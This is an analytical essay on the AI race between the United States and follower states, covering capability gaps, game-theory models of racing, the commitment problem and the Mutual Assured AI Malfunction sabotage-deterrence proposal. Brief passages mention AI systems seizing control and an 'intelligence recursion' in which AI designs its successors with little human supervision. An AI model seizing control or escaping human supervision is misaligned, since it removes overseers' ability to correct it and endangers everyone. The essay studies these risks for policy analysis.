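# Alternatives to racing for AI dominance: what states without the leading AI can do about the state that has it

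## Who leads in AI, who does not, and what the others can do

A state that falls behind in artificial intelligence can try to influence the leading state instead of racing to overtake it. It can threaten to sabotage the leading project, rely on nuclear weapons to limit what the leader could do with its lead, withhold supplies, trade for access, ask for binding promises, or negotiate limits on how fast anyone develops AI. The leading government may respond to any of these by slowing down and sharing what it has, or by hurrying, hiding its work and shutting others out.

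The leader is the state whose companies or agencies have the most capable AI systems, today the United States. Every other state is a follower. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems that exist at a given time. A middle power is an economically or technically important state with no frontier AI of its own, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Canada. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China, which is nearly the same group. American frontier systems belong to private companies, but the U.S. government can decide who uses them, as it did in June 2026 when it briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models.

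### What the race would be for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Governments care about either mostly because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defines it as having advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Supposedly, AGI would automate most or all labour, large groups of AI systems would then speed up research and economic growth, and superiority in technology and wealth would turn into military superiority. Many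 people add that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems, so a small lead could widen very quickly. If they are right, a six-month lead in AI is worth far more than a six-month lead in fighter aircraft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else so completely.

Racing means choosing AI policy mainly to reach such a capability before others do. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everybody else's. A state that spends heavily on AI is not necessarily racing, since it may want growth or better hospitals, neither of which requires being first. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some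 other state is racing or will. A follower has the most influence over the last assumption, because it may be that other state.

### How large the lead is

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match the best American models, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months.

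Tests from 2026 fall inside that range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which puts it about six months behind overall and four in cyber skills. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4's lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also suggests that the gap may be widening because American firms now use AI to build their next models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a gap of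 six to seven months from Epoch's data and guessed that it could reach nine. At that time, the best American model scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

Another estimate of the gap is much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a public set of tests, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. The scores may well be right, but two models can get similar scores on a test that is too easy to separate them. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 41.7% against 80.1% on a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Rankings also become outdated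 quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

Four to nine months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap, though no one can give a figure precise to the week. The comparisons cover only models that testers could access, and the strength of unreleased models on either side is guesswork.

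A few months can still be a big difference in what a system is able to do. In July UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and American government testing bodies, set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated corporate network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models reached 28.5. The team also gave it 41 known software flaws to exploit, and it never got as far as running code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest American models managed in 20 cases on average. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so none of these scores carries over directly to real attacks.)

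Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and nobody can later withdraw it. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a British government estimate that the lag in cyber skills is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the leader cut off a state with no frontier AI of its own, that state would fall back by roughly this lag, provided it had the chips to run the open model.

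The American lead is wider in computing power than in models. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. A chart in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the bank MUFG, draws partly on Epoch's data and gives the United States about 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%, though I would not rely heavily on the Chinese figure.

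Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the home country of the company that owns them, wherever they are located, and leaves out smuggled chips. Another Epoch analysis finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China's own production does not make up for the foreign chips it cannot buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

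The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, according to Poleg's reading of Epoch's database. The French company Mistral is the best-known exception, but the scores available for it are old. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 a month earlier, and China's DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139 that January.

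### Two kinds of follower

China could race, since it has the engineers, the money and about twice the electricity generation of the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that neither cheap power nor plentiful data makes up for this.

It is less clear whether China is racing. Chinese firms have put much of their effort into open models built on what DW calls "good enough" technology. This suits a country that wants AI in wide use and cannot buy the best chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* says both governments are internally split over whether the contest must end in a military showdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to AGI has started. The uncertainty affects American policy because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,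 has argued that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Most middle powers could not afford to catch up. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI, and a government with that much money would still need chips from the same few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises these states to compete instead at using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

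This changes what each kind of follower can offer. A promise not to race is worth something to Washington if it comes from China, which could break it, but very little if it comes from Canada. Middle powers have to offer other things, such as machines and materials that the leader needs, sites for data centres, or diplomatic support. They may also want different things. Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that a country badly placed for an AI-driven economy may have reason to try to slow AI progress altogether.

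*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that how much a middle power loses by being behind depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how much better the best systems are than open or cheap ones. When progress is fast and the difference is large, the leader has both the means and the motive to ration access.

### Threats and promises

Deterrence is preventing an action by threatening a penalty or by making the action unlikely to succeed. For example, a city can keep cars out of a fire lane with a heavy fine or a steel post. With either one, a sensible driver parks elsewhere, because parking in the lane would be too expensive or physically impossible.

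Compellence, a term coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, differs from deterrence in that it means forcing someone to stop or undo what they are already doing. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was already installing nuclear missiles in Cuba when the United States sent its navy to stop further deliveries and demanded that the missiles be removed. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because a government that stops partway is seen to give in, whereas one that never started can say it never meant to. The leading state's companies are already building AI, so asking that state to halt a training run is compellence, while asking it not to use its systems to disarm other states is deterrence.

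Either kind of threat must be credible, meaning the other side must believe that the threatener can and would carry it out. During the Cold War, the United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city against a Soviet attack, but the attack would have killed Americans, and few Soviet leaders could then have counted on the United States to stay out of the war.

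A threat also needs assurance, a believable promise not to carry it out if the other party complies. A shopkeeper pays protection money only if he thinks the gang will then leave his windows alone. Leader and follower both need assurance. The leader must believe that restraint will spare it from sabotage or embargo, and the follower must believe that the leader will not use its lead later, when it may be strong enough to break any deal (the commitment problem).

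### The options

Published advice to middle powers is mostly about trade. Forethought, a research group, proposes that they help the United States against China in return for continued access to frontier AI, and Chatham House recommends written agreements that guarantee access. Threats of sabotage and force appear mainly in the literature on great powers. One example is the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

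| Option | Who can use it | What it asks of the leader | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats | States with strong cyber forces or secret services, above all China and Russia | Give up any project that aims at dominance | At once if the leader believes the threat; an actual attack may take months to prepare |
| Force and nuclear deterrence | Force: states able to strike the leader's facilities. Nuclear deterrence: nuclear-armed states and, less directly, their allies | Do not use an AI lead to attack or coerce; a preventive attack asks nothing and tries to destroy the capability | At once for an existing arsenal; hours to weeks for an attack |
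| Withholding supplies | States that hold a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with very few suppliers, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea; China for some minerals | Change a policy in return for renewed supply | Months to years, since chips already installed keep running |
| Bargaining for access | Middle powers with something to trade | Let the follower keep using the best systems, on agreed terms | Months to negotiate; access can start on signature |
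| Binding promises | Any follower, if the leader agrees to bind itself | Commit in advance to share benefits and not to turn the lead against others | Days for a pledge; years for institutions that could enforce it |
| Negotiated limits | China directly; middle powers mostly in a coalition | Slow or cap development and accept checks | Months to open talks; usually years for a treaty |

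## How rivals' choices change what the leader gains by racing

Racing is worth more to the United States if China is racing too, or if American officials think it is. But researchers disagree about whether a follower that holds back makes the leader slow down or lets it win.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to take over AI research and superintelligence to follow about a year later. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* starts from the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and weapons beat a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons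 research into a few years, its owner might have a similar margin over everyone else.

Aschenbrenner also argues that China can compete in both computing power and algorithms. Theft could help it, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thinks who wins matters enormously, because an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections everywhere and never lose power.

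A further, less familiar premise is that a healthy lead will be decisive for safety. Aalborg University, which sets the chapter as required reading, lists this claim among its key sections. On this view, racing now lets a country be cautious later. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still finish first, but a two-week lead would be too short for that.

Official American advice and policy have also moved toward racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as a sign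 of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold.

People mean different things by winning the AI race. AI Frontiers reads the Action Plan as a bid for market share that treats AI as something like oil. A government with that aim wants to sell its systems to as many countries as possible, while one that expects a decisive military advantage wants to restrict access to them. Aschenbrenner's argument supports only the second policy, which should worry followers more.

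### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by scoring the outcomes as a believer in racing would. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A state therefore scores higher by racing, whether its rival races (2 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). So both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 if neither had raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change one number at a time.

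| Version | Neither races | One races alone | Both race | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each | Starting point |
| With catastrophic risks | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each | A race makes AI disasters and war more likely |
| With a doubtful prize | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each | The winner may not be able to dominate |
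| With cooperation | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each | Joint rules and checks reduce the risks, including the risk of war |

They claim only that the order of the outcomes is right, not that cooperation is worth exactly five times as much as a race.

The fall from 2 to 1 reflects several possible catastrophes. AI systems might seize control, or the people in charge of them might use them to rule everyone else. A frightened rival might start a war. A series of smaller disruptions might bring down institutions, or people might gradually hand over power to machines. Solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) would directly address only the first of these dangers. A race also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a system dangerous helps only if someone can then stop the system's development, and if progress is twice as fast,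 researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. However, the fall from 2 to 1 does not change what either state should do, because 1 is still better than 0.

Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 has a little more effect, because a state whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still never gives a lower payoff than restraint, and it gives a higher one if the rival races, so a government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

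Their conclusion therefore depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This change makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Taken literally, the final numbers favour restraint if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back.

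The 5 is also the easiest number to dispute, because it depends on rules and inspections that do not exist yet. Followers can do more to raise this number than any other, by offering the leader something it could not get alone. The 0 for a state left behind is doubtful too. If extinction is much worse than living under a rival's domination, joining a race may be worse than losing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, since they do not think any government is ever in that position. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar result by assuming that the racers' own beliefs are correct. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they argue, a race for it would be so likely to cause a great-power war or a loss of control that states concerned with survival should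 prefer to cooperate.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for when one game turns into the other. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

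When the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c, where A is the value of first place, B is the value of second place and x is the slow country's chance of winning. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, but two slow countries have no reason to speed up if c is larger. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and the slow country wins a quarter of the time. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a shared loss of 1 would not deter either country. If both could rely on the winner to share enough to make second place worth 7, the gain would fall to 0.75 and the same loss would deter them.

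In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. In the basic game, this follows from their assumption that a single accelerating country brings on the whole cost c, so another country adds no danger by joining in. They list this assumption among the model's limitations. If each extra racer made a catastrophe more likely, a government might sensibly hold back even if its rival was racing.

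They also let the game run over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off and ordinary AI development brings large benefits in the meantime, which suggests that cooperation gets harder as governments begin to expect AGI soon. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

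*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses the threshold as a probability. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A lone builder gains W if its system is safe and loses D if it is not. Building alone stops being attractive once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, but it still matters in practice because the worse losing would be, the surer a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

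*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe is, because fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting. This could happen if a government expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway. Its own restraint would not prevent the disaster, so a huge disaster would give it no more reason to hold back than a small one. Warnings about catastrophe should therefore have little effect on a government unless it believes that holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

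### What could shrink the prize

The lone racer's payoff fell from 4 to 3 because a winner may not get far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a decisive advantage requires a large lead, and followers have several ways to keep it small.

Imitation is a rival's cheapest option. Each addition of computing power and data improves the leader's model less than the last, while a follower already knows which methods work. The follower can also train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to customers, a technique known as distillation. China's average lag of seven months fits this, though a seven-month lead could matter much more if AI systems speed up AI research and the leader keeps the new methods to itself.

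Even a long lead in AI might take years to affect a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that AI progress is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Armies need factories to build drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

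A follower could also steal the leader's model. Copying the model's trained parameters would give it the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. On a common security scale from 1 to 5, a company at level 5 could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at 2 or 3 and thought it very unlikely that they could reach 4 or 5 within a few months. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected leaks to China ended in June 2026. Any American secrets that Chinese agencies obtained in that time did not close the gap. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, since a stolen model still needs computing power to run.

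Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could wipe out a lead, but concludes that the United States should guard its laboratories much more heavily and treat superintelligence as its most important defence project. So a follower that steals or distils models gives the leader a reason to hide its work and cut off foreign customers. Imitation by other routes may have the opposite effect. AI Frontiers points out that keeping a model secret is of little use if others quickly reproduce it and release their own version.

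A decisive advantage also requires that somebody controls the winning system. If AI systems began to improve one another very quickly, one country might pull far ahead within months, but its engineers would have very little time to check what they were building. The conditions most likely to produce an enormous lead are therefore also the most likely to leave no government in charge of it. That is no comfort to the follower, which would suffer from the same disaster. (A follower might also shorten the lead by sabotage.)

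### What the leader does when a follower holds back

If a follower stops racing, whether the leader also holds back depends on its view of the risks, the prize and the chances of cooperation. In the first version of the payoff table, the leader keeps racing because racing alone is worth 4 to it and mutual restraint is worth 3. In the last version, it holds back because mutual restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 3.

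American writers usually make the free-win objection about their own side. In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (reported in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A Chinese official could make the same objection about a Chinese moratorium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival is substantially less likely to race against a state that holds back, mainly because the rival has less to fear. They argue that a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless. They are more confident about this effect on perceptions than about the real payoffs.

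The oldest formal model of the problem, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives them some support. In the model, several teams of different capability each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, since caution takes time, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between the teams.

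If all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the top team leads by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the second team must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ to overtake it. That gives the second team an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking becomes worthwhile once s is greater than Δ/e, so the top team can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, its AI works only 30% of the time. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 60%.

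So the leader takes more care when the follower drops back and less when it catches up. The same result could support Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead improves safety, because the formula does not depend on whether the follower slowed down or the leader sped up. But the model takes capabilities as given. In reality, a leader that speeds up may push its rival to do the same, leaving the lead unchanged.

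More competitors usually make a disaster more likely, and so does more knowledge of teams' capabilities. In a model with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time if no team knows any capability, including its own. If every team knows all the capabilities, the figures rise to 67% and 83%, because teams that know they are nearly level cut corners to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A middle power that starts its own frontier project may therefore add to the danger, while one that joins an existing project does not.

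The result about knowing rivals' capabilities suggests that published tests of how far Chinese models trail American ones could encourage recklessness whenever the gap looks small. This complicates any agreement, because two states that have promised to slow down each need to see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

Roussel and colleagues give more attention to the follower's temptation to race. In their model, a state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In a winner-takes-all race with fairly predictable technology, a leader might win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. By their formulas, this leader does better to pause if the follower pauses, even if it sees no harm in losing control beyond the loss of the prize. The follower, however,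 races against a pausing leader unless it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader pauses even against a racing follower if it thinks losing control would be at least about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If both states' estimates fall between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

On these numbers, restraint by a distant follower does not tempt the leader to race, but restraint by a close rival might. When the two sides are level, either will exploit the other's pause unless it rates the harm from losing control above about 1.6. All these thresholds are probably too low for a long moratorium, because a state that pauses in this model only proceeds more slowly and safely and can still finish first, whereas a real ban might require the leader to give up the prize for decades.

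### Whether China is racing

China may already be holding back. If so, American policy would be a partial test of how a leader responds to a rival's restraint. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, published *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a study of the idea that the United States and China are in a race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment and the concentration of resources showed that China was racing to build AGI. They add that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight.

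Releasing its best models openly is only weak evidence that a state isn't trying to build a decisive lead, because a state that is behind has much less to guard. Such a state can also use free models to take customers from American companies, as AI Frontiers suggests China may be doing.

Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may prioritize wide use of AI over developing the most advanced models. People who think China is racing often point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But that is one company's plan, and American companies have spent several times as much.

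The judgement had not changed much by late 2026. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper, so their conclusion is hardly independent of it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, though its author is unsure how to interpret the remark.

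China has probably not been racing in the full sense. The reason is much harder to establish, because a government that cannot buy enough advanced chips behaves a lot like one that does not want to race. The shortage could end, so American officials have little reason to assume that China's current behaviour will last.

If China has been holding back, that has not persuaded the White House, where Trump still talks about AI as a contest that somebody will win. But the size of the gap has had some effect on American developers. Dario Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, which means they could slow down for longer if China fell further behind. Perhaps the gap has had more influence than China's restraint because outsiders can measure it, while they have to guess what China intends.

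### Why a deal can fail even when both sides want one

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep its word. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the danger is greatest when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot hand over enough in advance to compensate its rival. A lead in AI could cause such a shift. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

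In an invented example, a leader and a follower have 10 units to divide over ten periods, each worth 1. If the follower attacks now, it expects to get 40% of the total, or 4, and to lose 1 in the war, which leaves 3. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole first period, worth 1. After that the leader is so strong that the follower can keep only 0.05 in each of the other nine periods, or 0.45 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45, so the follower attacks. The leader gets the remaining 60%, or 6, and also loses 1 in the war, which leaves 5.

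Both sides would do better than war if the leader could bind itself to hand over 0.35 in every period. The follower would get 3.5 and the leader 6.5. Any fixed share between 0.3 and 0.5 is at least as good as war for both sides, because the war destroys 2 of the 10 units. But in the second period the leader could cut the share to 0.05, and the follower could no longer do anything about it. The follower knows this from the start, so an unenforceable offer of 0.35 does not stop the attack.

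Peace can hold without any promise if war would be more damaging. If the follower's losses from war are 3, attacking leaves it with only 1, and the leader can satisfy it by conceding slightly more than half of the first period. The follower then ends up with only 1 to 1.45, compared with the 3.5 it would have received under a binding agreement.

A smaller shift in power can also remove the follower's reason to attack, and it leaves the follower better off. If the follower expected to keep slightly more than 0.22 of each later period, waiting could be worth more than the 3 it would get by attacking. Imitation can make waiting more attractive in this way, because a follower that expects to stay a few months behind has less to fear than one that expects to fall years behind. A leader that hides its work and shuts others out lowers what the follower can expect to keep, which gives the follower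 more reason to attack early.

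## Threatening to sabotage the leader's project

A state that fears falling far behind could damage the leader's AI project instead of going to war over it, or threaten to do so and hope the threat is enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers will come to threaten one another in this way by default, and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

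### The argument for MAIM

A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it does not. Other governments have reason to fear for their survival in both cases, so when a rival is close to building superintelligence, they do not need to work out which is more likely.

That government also has a fairly cheap way to respond. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of their best chips for months or years. Damaging such a project should cost far less than building a competing one. The paper concludes that rivals will therefore damage it, and that a leader that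 expects this will not make the attempt.

The threat covers only some AI work, mainly an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, whereas people today do the research with AI as an assistant. In a recursion, thousands of AI systems would design their own successors with very little human supervision, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. This would also make a loss of control more likely, so Hendrycks and Khoja think even the leader's allies would be alarmed.

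MAIM is both a prediction about how states will behave and a recommendation that they make the arrangement work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will set American AI back by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how the full sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

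### The escalation ladder

The proposed attacks escalate from covert sabotage, which a state can deny, to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the leader has a chance to stop its project before the attacks escalate further.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to one another in advance, so that a limited attack does not look like the start of a war. They also want rivals to keep discussing which projects they would not tolerate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. The more stable versions of MAIM need a treaty, unlike the simplest ones.

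A less comfortable measure is for the leader not to protect its projects too well, because a heavily defended project looks like a bid for dominance. According to Delaney, this means a government that wants MAIM to work should not bring its AI companies up to level 5, the top of the usual security scale. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to spy on the projects and sabotage them. I doubt that anyone could tune security so finely, and an American president would have trouble defending the attempt to Congress.

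### What the follower can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay, David Abecassis, who writes for himself rather than for the institute, gives seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
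3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The target believes that the threatening state is able to act.
5. The target believes that it is willing to act.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target would gain.
7. The target's government takes costs and benefits into account at all.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines the second condition. Arnold worries that governments will watch chips, computing power and data centres but miss advances in algorithms, model design and the use of data, which can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, built for far less than American companies were spending, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

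However, R1 is evidence of how well the leader can monitor a follower, and a follower relying on MAIM has to monitor the leader. Arnold thinks China has the easier job, since American laboratories have weak security and Chinese ones work closely with a government that is good at catching spies. Some of his other worries apply whichever country is monitoring the other. More than a dozen American laboratories may be doing relevant work, often at several sites. A breakthrough could also come faster than any agency could report it. And a state can't tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing its work.

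A state that can't see clearly what its rival is doing can miss a real bid for superintelligence (a false negative) or sabotage something harmless (a false positive). For example, it might see a rival buy a large number of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. A government that thinks a false negative would end its independence will tend to act on thin evidence. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers, so both sides might expect to win.

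Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would still spy on one another, misread what they found and panic, but without any agreed warnings or inspections. This is partly right, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion would lose credibility if it missed one, which gives it another reason to act even when it is unsure one is happening.

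### Where the red line is

The leader could also approach a recursion so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. This may already be happening without anybody intending it. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies that AI is arguably starting to speed up its own development.

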